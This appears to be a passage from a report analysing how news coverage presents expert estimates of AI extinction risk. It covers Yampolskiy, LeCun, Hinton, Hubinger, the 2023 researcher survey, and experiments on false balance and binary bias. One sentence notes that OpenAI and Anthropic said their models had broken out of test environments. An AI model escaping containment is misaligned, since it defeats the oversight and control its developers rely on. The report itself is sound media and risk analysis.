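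Altchek's Business Insider story, *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out*, reported that Yampolskiy had told Fridman the risk was 99.9 percent within the next hundred years. Both the number and the time limit had come from Fridman, the host, and the story dropped some of the nines. The headline did not misstate Yampolskiy's general view, since he had already given near-certain figures elsewhere, but it made his answer sound like a calculation.

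In 2024 the same man's opinion appeared in at least four numerical forms:

| Source | Chance of doom | Implied chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| International Business Times UK | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| Altchek | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fridman's introduction | 99.99% "and many more nines" | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| TechRadar | 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million |

The implied chance of survival varies by a factor of a million, and no argument or discovery explains the changes.

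Altchek's text was much better than its headline suggests. Altchek gave the engineers' range of 1 to 20 percent in the first paragraph and, in the second, reported that a study of 2,700 AI researchers had found "only a 5% chance" of human extinction, a loose description of ESPAI's median answer. Near the end, Altchek added that most people in the field accept some risk but think a bad outcome less likely than Yampolskiy does. Few of the other stories about him seem to have included anything as useful as this simple weight-of-evidence statement.

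A Windows Central story based on the same podcast again compared Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent with Musk's 20 percent and described Musk as "seemingly optimistic".

### Two camps without two extreme figures

LeCun repeated his view in the Wall Street Journal on 11 October 2024, in a profile by Christopher Mims headlined *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*. Asked whether AI would become a threat to humanity, LeCun called the idea "complete B.S." As in his comment to the BBC, he dismissed the risk without giving a number. His main reason was that AI systems of the time lacked abilities that even a cat has, such as lasting memory and an understanding of the physical world.

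Some journalists divided experts into two camps even when the people they quoted did not hold extreme views. In Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (November 2024), the journalist Brooke Borel interviewed two experts with "opposing opinions". She introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, as "our so-called AI Doomer". But when she asked whether AI would kill everyone, he said it might and put the chance at about 20 percent.

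Kokotajlo then gave about 70 percent as the chance of "some sort of catastrophe". Some lists put his p(doom) at 20 percent and others at 70 percent, probably because he gave the two figures for different events. A reporter could have used the higher figure for a more frightening headline without misquoting him, as long as readers did not take "catastrophe" to mean extinction.

The label "doomer" may mislead listeners more than either number does. It suggests someone who expects doom, but Kokotajlo thought humanity had about a four in five chance of avoiding extinction. A content analysis that recorded only probabilities would classify his estimate as a middle figure and miss the framing of the debate as two camps.

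Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (February 2024) used a similar division under the heading "doom or boom". The optimists in that story were "effective accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and without limits. Axios also quoted one of its own editors, Scott Rosenberg, who criticised the framing. He pointed out that both camps assume AI will be enormously powerful, and that this belief suits people who work on AI because it puts them at the centre of events. A story that offers only these two camps leaves out anyone who thinks AI will matter about as much as earlier technologies did.

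### A conditional title in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title describes what they expect to happen if anyone creates superintelligence with methods like today's, without predicting that anyone will.

Someone can be nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone if built and still have a middling p(doom). Suppose they are 98 percent sure that it would, but see only a 50 percent chance that anyone will build it and no other route to doom. Their p(doom) is then 0.98 × 0.50, or 49 percent. Yudkowsky is pessimistic on both counts, and lists of estimates give his p(doom) as above 95 percent. But a reader cannot infer that from the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because someone could agree with it and still be fairly hopeful.

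Yampolskiy's statements have the same structure. He told Fridman that he saw no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and that the only way to win was not to play. He supports AI systems built for narrow purposes, such as predicting protein shapes. Headlines that gave his figure as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity left out the condition and the exception.

Reviewers handled the condition in different ways. Steven Levy wrote in WIRED that the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, should have said "will" instead of "would", because its authors do not expect the world to take the steps needed to prevent that outcome. When he asked them, both said they expected to die that way. Levy's change from a conditional claim to an unconditional one therefore reflected what the authors believed.

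In Vox, Sigal Samuel described the book as the product of a worldview and contrasted that worldview with the one held by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive gradually, as those of electricity did. This contrast is more informative than one with someone who simply calls the danger absurd, because Narayanan and Kapoor offer a rival account of how AI will develop. They also answer Rosenberg's complaint, since they reject the assumption that AI will soon be overwhelmingly powerful.

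Yudkowsky and Soares object to p(doom) figures themselves. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares the exchange of such numbers in Silicon Valley to trading baseball cards. It also distinguishes two reasons for a high p(doom): some people think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others think it can but won't. If most pessimists think prevention is possible but the public assumes they don't, people may give up on it and make the prediction come true. Reporters who quote a near-certain figure could avoid this by also asking what would change the figure.

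### The same pair in research and later coverage

Researchers also introduce the subject with the two extremes. The introduction to Field's paper, for example, calls the gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun a "massive divergence". Two paragraphs later, Field cites an ESPAI finding that roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. The introduction does not mention that the median was 5 percent.

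Field had a practical reason to think of Yampolskiy. The paper gives an email address at the University of Louisville, where Yampolskiy teaches, and its survey statements draw on his classification of objections to AI safety. The pairing also suits an introduction meant to explain why experts disagree, since two people who disagree completely make the question clear. A journalist could use extremes for the same reason, so their use does not by itself indicate sensationalism.

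The pairing has lasted beyond 2025. When Axios listed the odds of doom in September 2026, it put Yampolskiy first and LeCun second. It described other estimates as "similarly scattered", but the three it gave, from Musk, Amodei and Hinton, were clustered between 10 and 25 percent, with Yampolskiy and LeCun as outliers on either side.

### The case for opposed voices

Editors have a reasonable case for interviewing people at the extremes. Fridman made part of it when he said he was excited about the future but did not want to go into it "with blinders on". His own estimate is far from Yampolskiy's. In a June 2025 episode with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, Fridman put his p(doom) at about 10 percent. (The podcast tally that credits Pichai with 10 percent may have confused the guest with the host.)

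Opposing views can also make an argument easier to follow. Fridman read Yampolskiy two of LeCun's claims and asked him to respond. The first was that people build AI and therefore control what it becomes. Yampolskiy said this had been true of older programs, whose rules engineers wrote by hand, but not of current models. He compared these to plants that developers water and then study to find out what has grown. LeCun's second claim was that open research and freely shared software are the best ways to reduce the risks. Yampolskiy agreed that this had been "completely right" in the past but thought it would become dangerous once AI systems could act on their own.

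The exchange shows that the two men disagree about whether engineers understand what they make and whether lessons from weak systems will apply to strong ones. A listener could not learn this from the figures of 99.99 percent and 0.01 percent alone. The exchange would have been less sharp if both men had put the risk between 3 and 8 percent.

Both views appear to be sincere. Yampolskiy said that in 2011 he proposed using mathematical proofs to make AI safe, but later concluded that they could never fully guarantee safety. LeCun has rejected the threat in similar terms since at least 2023, in interviews, in debate and on social media. A newspaper that ignored either man because his estimate was unusual would suppress a serious argument, and the head of AI research at a company like Meta is newsworthy whatever his colleagues think.

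Critics can accept all of this and still object to the coverage. A person's sincerity is not evidence that their view is common, and readers need to know both the arguments and how many experts accept them. Weiss-Blatt makes a harsher charge, that irrational fears "sell" and benefit the people who spread them. The wording of some headlines fits that explanation, but she offers no data on readership or on how editors made their choices. Fridman's introduction also shows that someone can seek out an extreme guest for other reasons.

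A story can also be clear without using the two ends of the scale, since a typical superforecaster and a typical AI safety leader would disagree about many of the same things. Simon Fraser University, in its compilation of estimates, sorts people mainly by their reasoning about whether humans can control AI from the outside, and only secondarily by their numbers. Its four groups range from those who think such control is sufficient to those who think nobody can solve the problem. A reporter who chose one person from each group would cover more of the argument than a reporter who chose any two people.

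Yudkowsky and Soares's site suggests another defence: the exact number hardly matters. In their view, even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm, so a reader who wrongly believes that experts are split between 0 and 99 percent may still reach the right conclusion about what to do. Many people would accept the premise about 5 percent, but whether a risk deserves action is a separate question from how experts divide over its size, and being right about the first doesn't excuse misleading readers about the second. Readers with that false impression could just as easily dismiss the subject because they assume that experts who disagree so completely cannot know anything.

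The simplest remedy is to keep the guest with the extreme estimate and add the missing context. Altchek reported the survey in two short sentences directly above Yampolskiy's estimate, though the headline still used the 99.9 percent figure.

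## News stories that led with a figure in between

Several widely read stories about AI extinction risk led with a figure between near-zero and near-certain. They are the best evidence against the claim that coverage overrepresents the extremes, although some misreported the figure and others used one well above the researchers' median.

### The 5 percent headlines of January 2024

When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey results in January 2024, many outlets led with the median of 5 percent. Scientific American called the headlines "variations on one theme". A typical one was Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

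News outlets made the same survey result sound alarming or comforting. On 4 January, FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) presented it as a minimum, while Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) presented it as good news. IT Brew began with "Phew", then asked whether 5 percent was good or bad. Business Insider also mentioned LeCun's scepticism, but much later in the article than the survey result.

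Many reports got the details wrong, including those from Gizmodo, Business Insider, The Independent (*Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*), IFLScience and the technology site Decrypt.

| Outlet | What it reported | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | Almost 58% of researchers put the risk at about 5% | 58% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more |
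| The Independent | 48% of participants saw a 5% chance | 48% of the optimists, and 58% of all respondents, gave 5% or more |
| IFLScience | The mean prediction was 5% | The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2% |
| Gizmodo | A 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity | The question about losing control had a median of 10% |
| Decrypt | 5% of researchers were worried | The median researcher gave a 5% chance |

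Business Insider's mistake, which FOX 9 repeated in its text, makes researchers look much more united than they are. About two-thirds of that 58 percent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 percent or more.

Decrypt confused a probability with a share of people. Its version describes a small worried minority and a large unworried majority, which is not what the survey found. If all 100 people in a group put the risk at 5 percent, the median is 5 percent, but if 5 are worried and the other 95 see no risk, the median is zero.

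Some outlets were more careful. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* correctly reported that a majority gave 5 percent or more. It also quoted Katja Grace, who thought the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, on a sports and entertainment site, attributed the 5 percent to "over 1,500" researchers, probably making the same mistake as Business Insider. But it also copied much of the study's abstract, including the finding that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

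Most of this coverage misled readers by understating how much researchers disagree, which is the opposite of the problem the claim describes. Someone who saw only the headlines might think that researchers agree on 5 percent, when the middle half of their answers probably ran from 1 to 20 percent.

### Hinton's and Amodei's estimates

In December 2024, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* opened with that figure in October 2025. The article then gave five experts' answers to the title question, and three of them said no.

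Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent is unusual because, as he has explained, it takes account of the opinions of everybody he knows as well as his own. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as putting the risk at more than 50 percent in 2024, but he has said he tends not to give that figure because other people think the risk is lower. The 10 to 20 percent figure is closer to an informal average of expert opinion than most p(doom) figures are, though it covers only Hinton's acquaintances and is still two to four times the survey median.

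In September 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Windows Central took this to mean a 25 percent chance of "AI dooming us all", although things could go very badly without anything close to extinction. It added that Amodei must see a 75 percent chance of avoiding that outcome. Reporters can usually give this second number in one sentence, and it makes a middle figure harder to mistake for a prediction of disaster.

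### Coxon, Hubinger and the headlines of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In another post he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Neither post gave a probability.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave the number in a reply about 80 minutes later. He wrote that Coxon was right, that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The reply had 40.2 million views by 10 September, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

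Of 16 headlines about the episode from the following week, 5 included the 10% figure. CBS News used *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and both Sky News (2026) and Tom's Hardware used *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The other two were *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) and *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

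The other 11 had no number. Four used a version of Coxon's phrase about gambling:

- an Associated Press story that appeared as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)
- The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)
- the story by Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*
- the Semafor story by Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*

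Three stories said AI could kill everyone: Zeteo's, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and Axios' explainer on p(doom). The last four, from PBS, Axios, Semafor and TIME, used more general language about danger, extinction or a "tipping point". None of the 16 stories contained a near-certain or near-zero figure, but they are not a random sample, so they give only a rough idea of how common each approach was.

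The stories often included the number in their text. Fortune (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for example, both quoted it after Coxon's warning. People who saw only a headline had to guess the probability, because "could kill us all" is equally true at 1, 10 or 90 percent. The first sentence of Axios's explainer was just as vague, because it described Hubinger's estimate as a "non-zero chance", which would also cover one in a billion.

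Maxwell's headline also altered Hubinger's claim by shortening "more than 10 percent" to "10%", which turned a minimum into an estimate. Hubinger's phrase could literally mean 95 percent, but he would probably have named a much higher number if he had meant one, so it seems reasonable to classify his estimate as a middle figure.

The time limit caused more confusion. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Axios's first report merged the two by saying Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gave Hubinger's estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, a considerably stronger claim than he made.

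Axios's explainer also included a chart showing expert estimates of a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, and a 21 percent chance from cyberattacks and weapons. These figures came from the survey of 272 experts in which a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe. Readers of an article about how AI could kill everyone might well mistake them for estimates of extinction risk and conclude that Hubinger's figure was low.

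Other insiders expressed concern without giving a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction" but thought humanity would need to be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, whose percentages had made headlines in 2023, now spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. But Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate.

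### Dismissals and complaints about made-up numbers

The most prominent dismissals included no numbers. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The Daily Wire called the reaction "hysteria", pointed out that Coxon was not a senior employee, and complained that news reports had not mentioned how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. These points give some reason to discount Coxon's view, but not that of Hubinger, who leads a team.

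A count of probabilities would not include either dismissal. But someone who followed the news that week could have come away thinking there were two opposed camps, even though the leading number was in the middle. Trump's remark is evidence of a political division rather than a division among experts, but audiences may not distinguish the two.

Other critics objected to the number itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold argued that a percentage from an "alignment science lead" sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. He linked to a post by another engineer, Bryan Cantrill, arguing that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation instead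 of data.

The criticism of the evidence is correct. The charge of false precision is weaker, since "more than 10 percent" is a very rough figure, much less precise than the 99.999999 percent that reporters have attributed to Yampolskiy. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to warn about them without inventing probabilities. But when a warning says only that AI "could kill us all", audiences cannot tell whether the speaker thinks this is unlikely or almost inevitable.

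Shendruk rejects the numbers, but her article shows how easily a list of named people can lean towards alarm. Her table gives p(doom) figures for five people, none of them a sceptic: Altman at more than zero, Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, Musk at 10 to 30, Dan Hendrycks at more than 80 and Yudkowsky at more than 95. She also discussed the 2022 forecasting tournament, a better guide to expert opinion than the table, where the highest group median for extinction by 2100 was 4.75 percent.

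According to Axios, many people saw the warning in Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's public share offering. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, rejected the marketing theory and wrote that he would give up his shares in the company for a 1 percent better chance of survival. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation.

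### Coverage that leans high without being bimodal

The estimates from Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei are higher than most researchers' but not extraordinary. On ESPAI's question about the next 100 years, 41 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" is closest to the survey's "extremely bad" outcomes, for which one respondent in ten gave 25 percent or more, so his estimate would be near the edge of the top tenth.

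Hubinger's estimate is further from the median than it looks, because it covers only ten years. If researchers spread their 5 percent evenly over a century, the risk in each decade would be about 0.5 percent, and Hubinger's figure would be at least 20 times as high. They probably don't expect an even spread, so the real ratio is uncertain, but Hubinger's figure must be more than twice as high because the risk in a decade can't exceed the risk in the century that contains it. This comparison uses answers from 2023, and the gap will be smaller if researchers have since become more worried.

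Coverage leans high if the estimates it quotes are typically above those of researchers. It is bimodal if they cluster at the two ends. This table compares the invented group of ten researchers from the start of this report with two invented sets of quotations:

| Group | Estimates, in percent | Median | Near-certain or near-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.01, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 99 | 5% | 2 of 10 |
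| Coverage that leans high | 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 25, 25 | 15% | 0 of 10 |
| Bimodal coverage | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 10, 20, 99, 99, 99, 99 | 15% | 8 of 10 |

Both sets of quotations have a median three times that of the researchers, and both would mislead readers. The first makes the typical expert seem more worried than they are, and it understates disagreement because it leaves out everyone below 5 percent. A reporter could correct this by adding the survey median or a less worried researcher. The second makes experts seem split into two camps with almost nobody in between, which a reporter could correct by adding people with middle figures.

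Stories built on Hinton, Hubinger or Amodei fit the first pattern, and stories that pair Yampolskiy with LeCun fit the second. Axios's explainer fits both because its list opens with Yampolskiy and LeCun and then adds estimates of 10 to 25 percent. The 5 percent headlines fit neither because they gave the right median but left out the spread.

Coverage could lean high even if reporters did not prefer alarming figures, because worried people are more likely to volunteer a number. The If Anyone Builds It website lists several well-known researchers and executives with middle figures, including Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind at about 20 percent and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, at 50 percent. Jan Leike of Anthropic gave a range of 10 to 90 percent. The list does not represent researchers in general, but it shows that a reporter can find a famous, worried expert who is not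 nearly certain of doom.

### The number or the messenger

News stories had reported middle figures for years before September 2026. Bove's headline about Christiano's 10 to 20 percent dates from May 2023. Amodei, the head of Hubinger's company, gave a figure of 25 percent, more than twice Hubinger's minimum, yet the wider public seems to have discovered p(doom) only a year later. The size of the number therefore cannot explain why Hubinger's post spread so far.

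Seniority alone doesn't explain it either. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at Oxford that AI still had a "non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet" (NDTV, *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*). Yet Fortune (2026) described Coxon's message, which came four months later, as the first AI warning to go truly mainstream.

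Fortune (2026) examined why this episode differed from at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety, including a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for help pacing AI development. Fortune pointed to the current employees who publicly backed Coxon, including Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team. Marks wrote that the more senior the employees, the more concerned they are. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. The timing may also have helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments.

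View counts suggest that the number was not essential. Coxon's resignation post, which contained no probability, passed 110 million views. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views when Zeteo published, against 24.1 million for the particular post he was answering. Unlike that post, the reply had a number, an exclamation about killing all humans, a serving safety lead as its author, and an admission that his company had no plan. The view counts don't show which of these differences mattered most.

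The story probably drew attention because of who was speaking, and some outlets used the number as their headline. If so, the episode is weaker evidence against the claim than its huge audience suggests. It shows that a middle figure can lead the news, but a serving safety lead who put the risk at 95 percent might have drawn just as much attention.

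## Experiments on how people judge expert disagreement

Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on film reviews, economics, climate change and party politics to test whether presenting opposing views gives people a false picture of what a whole group thinks. The results suggest that it can make a group look more divided than it is, though the effects are often small and some studies found none.

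### Two comments beside a full count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told every participant exactly how many experts held each view. This was a demanding test of the title's question, because someone who fully used that count would have no reason to change their view of expert opinion after reading one comment from each side.

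Three of the four experiments used films. Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, recruited Americans online and asked them to estimate the overall scores, from 0 to 100, of ten unnamed films on a review site. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and had given the other five mixed reviews. One group saw only a table with the number of positive, neutral and negative reviews of each film. Another group also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, both labelled as such.

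People who read the two excerpts were slightly worse at telling the praised films from the others. In the table below, the effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average scores on Koehler's measure of this ability, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiment | Praised films, count only | Praised films, count and excerpts | Mixed films, count only | Mixed films, count and excerpts | Effect size (d) |
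|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (184 people) | 90.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 0.29 |
| Second (275 people) | 89.6 | 87.1 | 56.4 | 54.3 | 0.35 |
| Third (281 people) | 88.9 | 84.0 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 0.59 |

Across the three experiments, the excerpts lowered the average estimate by about 3 points for praised films and 1 point for mixed ones. The effect was largest in the third experiment, where participants could not skip the excerpts because they had to rate each one before judging the film. In the first experiment, the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

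The sample sizes exclude people who failed an attention check and people who barely distinguished the two kinds of film. The second exclusion is questionable because it depends on the outcome Koehler was measuring. But it removed the people who were worst at telling the films apart, so if anything it probably made the effect look smaller.

In the third experiment, participants also rated how much the critics had agreed overall. Those who had read the opposed excerpts gave ratings about 1.1 standard deviations lower than those who had seen only the counts. One of the two statements they rated was that the reviews of a film "often disagreed with one another", which was true of the excerpts, so some of them may have been describing the excerpts and not the critics as a whole.

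Another group read two typical reviews instead of extreme ones. They rated the critics' agreement about 0.9 standard deviations higher than people who saw only the counts did, so quoting two people from the middle can also mislead. A story that interviewed two researchers who both said 5 percent might make the field look more united than it is, as many headlines did in January 2024.

Koehler's fourth experiment used the opinions of a panel of leading American economists. Each of the 393 participants read one of four statements and saw what percentage of the panel agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93 percent thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, and 2 percent disagreed. They were divided on the other two. On one of these, 38 percent thought a higher federal minimum wage would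 make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed.

Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. Koehler then asked everyone how much the panel agreed, how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement, and how likely it was that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion. The last question has a correct answer, the sum of the squared shares of the panel holding each opinion. For the carbon tax it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87 percent. For the minimum wage, where 27 percent were uncertain, it is 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36², or about 35 percent.

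Again, people who read the comments distinguished less sharply between strong and weak agreement. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation that the experiment's other factors did not explain, and it was not statistically significant on the question about 20 further economists. The comments made the panel look more divided on the statements with strong agreement, such as those about the carbon tax and surge pricing for taxis, but hardly changed how people saw the issues on which economists were divided.

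### Why people generalise from a chosen pair

One possible explanation is that people do not allow for how the speakers were chosen. Koehler cites a 1980 study by Ruth Hamill and colleagues in which participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. Even when they knew the researchers had chosen him because he was unusually cruel, they tended to generalise from him to other guards.

Suppose a reader mistakes Yampolskiy and LeCun for two AI researchers picked at random. Before learning their views, the reader considers it equally likely that AI researchers are split evenly between near-certain and near-zero views or that they resemble ESPAI's respondents. Two people picked at random from an evenly split field would hold opposite views 50 percent of the time, compared with at most 9 percent for two people picked from those who answered ESPAI's first extinction question. After learning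 that the two men hold opposite views, the reader should put the chance of an even split at 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.09), or about 85 percent.

If the reporter would have looked for two guests with opposite views in either case, the pair is no evidence about the rest of the field, and the reader should stay at 50 percent. Readers can easily miss this because stories rarely explain how the reporter chose the guests.

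Koehler also suggests that two opposed comments may lead people to picture the experts as evenly divided, which pulls their estimates towards an even split. Alternatively, the conflict may make people less sure of everything they have read, including the count. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

Earlier studies, which Koehler summarises, had mixed results. Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues found that falsely balanced newspaper articles about vaccines and autism made readers think experts were more divided and less certain. Julia Corbett and Jessica Durfee found in 2004 that a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed to readers, but mentioning other studies with opposite results did. In a 2012 experiment by Jakob Jensen and Ryan Hurley, conflicting news articles increased perceived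 uncertainty about one scientific controversy and reduced it for another.

These earlier readers did not see a count of expert opinion, and people reading the news usually don't either. Koehler expects opposing comments to have more influence when they are vivid and the count is in the background. He suggests that a video of two experts debating might distort impressions more than written comments do. That seems plausible for an event like the Toronto debate, but the experiments did not test it.

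### Sorting numbers into two bins

People may also simplify the numbers themselves. Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*, ran six studies with 1,851 participants to test whether people reduce graded evidence to two categories. In one study, 605 people each read 17 claims of varying strength about a single topic. One claim might be that a new medicine made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then chose a rating that summed up the evidence.

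The ratings were related to what Fisher and Keil call an imbalance score, the number of positive claims minus the number of negative ones. This score does not depend on how strong each claim is. For example, three claims that a medicine makes hunger twice as likely and two that it makes hunger eight times less likely give a score of +1, although the two negative claims are much stronger.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, the first claim people saw also influenced their summaries. The same bias appeared when they looked at bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and when they compared menu prices or factories' carbon dioxide output.

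If people treat p(doom) figures this way, their picture of the field will depend on where they draw the line. The invented group of ten researchers from the start of this report gave estimates of 0.01, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 99 percent:

| Boundary | Below it | At or above it | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (is doom likely?) | 9 | 1 | Almost nobody expects doom |
| 5% (is the risk serious?) | 4 | 6 | Researchers are split, and slightly more are worried |

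Readers who draw the boundary at 50 percent group a researcher who says 20 percent with LeCun, while those who draw it at 5 percent group the same researcher with Yampolskiy. Undark's podcast did something similar when it introduced Kokotajlo, who put the chance of extinction at about 20 percent, as a "doomer". Two extreme figures fall on opposite sides of either boundary, so both kinds of reader see an even split.

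The comparison is imperfect because Fisher and Keil's claims about the medicine had a natural midpoint, no effect, while a probability of extinction has no obvious one. In related work on probabilities, *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil found across eight studies that people treat uncertain information as either true or false when they use it to draw further conclusions. Someone who accepts a 10 percent risk of extinction might therefore still think about the future as if the risk were zero.

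Removing extreme numbers might not help. Ocean (2023) tested this with online product ratings. Removing extreme ratings while keeping the mean the same did not change how good people thought the products were, on average, and neither did flagging suspicious ratings or warning people about manipulated reviews. The mean influenced people's judgments most, but there were also signs of a binary bias, in which most ratings above two stars had a similar positive effect.

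This null result may not apply to p(doom) estimates, because removing the extremes from them would change the mean. In the invented group, dropping 0.01 and 99 percent lowers the mean from 15.3 to about 6.8 percent. If readers average the figures they see, as Ocean's participants seem to have done, a single near-certain figure will influence them more than any other answer.

### Stories about a divided public

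News coverage can also describe a division directly. Levendusky and Malhotra (2015), in *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, studied stories about the gap between Democratic and Republican voters in the United States. Among the newspaper articles they examined, nearly 70 percent of the news reports illustrated the gap with particular people.

The main experiment used a nationally representative sample of 1,587 Americans. Each person read one of three articles, which they were led to believe came from USA Today. One described voters as deeply divided, another as moderate, and the third was about a television programme. Respondents then placed a typical Democratic voter and a typical Republican voter on seven-point scales for issues such as taxes and immigration. The distance between the two positions measured how polarized they thought the public was.

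People who had read about a divided public placed the two voters further apart than did people who had read about a moderate public. The difference was 3.6 percent of the largest possible distance, or about a fifth of a point out of six, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). It was larger, at about 6 percent, for capital gains tax and immigration, where the questions did not tell people each party's position.

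Even this small difference is hard to attribute to the polarized article alone, because it was measured against an article that pushed readers in the opposite direction. The polarized article also described hostility and a refusal to compromise, so readers may have reacted to the tone as well as the disagreement.

The effects on readers' own views were clearer. Those who read the polarized article took positions that were less extreme by 4.5 percent of the scale, or nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. But they also liked the opposing party less, rating its supporters 3.6 degrees lower on a 100-point "feeling thermometer". Levendusky and Malhotra argue that readers saw the people in the article as examples of how not to be.

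In a follow-up experiment, readers rated the people in the polarized article as more typical of their parties than the people in the moderate one. For the opposing party, the difference was 1.1 points on a four-point scale. This result is the most relevant to AI coverage because it suggests that readers will accept an extreme person as a normal member of a group. It might not fully apply to AI researchers, because most American readers already had opinions about the two parties, whereas many people have never thought about what AI researchers believe.

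An earlier experiment by Douglas Ahler seems to conflict with the main study. Ahler gave people information about a divided electorate, and they became more extreme. Levendusky and Malhotra point out that Ahler's participants had volunteered for political surveys and saw the information as numbers, not as a news story with characters. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so it is unclear how reading about two opposed AI experts would change readers' own opinions.

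Even if readers did become more moderate, the middle of a probability scale is a poor estimate to settle on. On many political issues, plenty of people hold a position halfway between the two sides. But someone who settles halfway between 0.01 and 99 percent has a p(doom) of about 50 percent, which is ten times the researchers' median.

### Effects on concern, trust and support for policy

A distorted impression of what experts think matters more if it changes what people worry about or want governments to do. Most of the evidence concerns climate change, where at least 97 percent of the scientific literature supports the conclusion that human activity is changing the climate. According to the "gateway belief" model, what people think scientists agree on affects their own beliefs about climate change, which then affect their worry and their support for action.

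Rode et al. (2021) consider the first step well supported, since telling people about the consensus usually raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. They find the later steps less clear, because some experiments found that consensus messages increased belief in global warming and support for action, but others found no effect.

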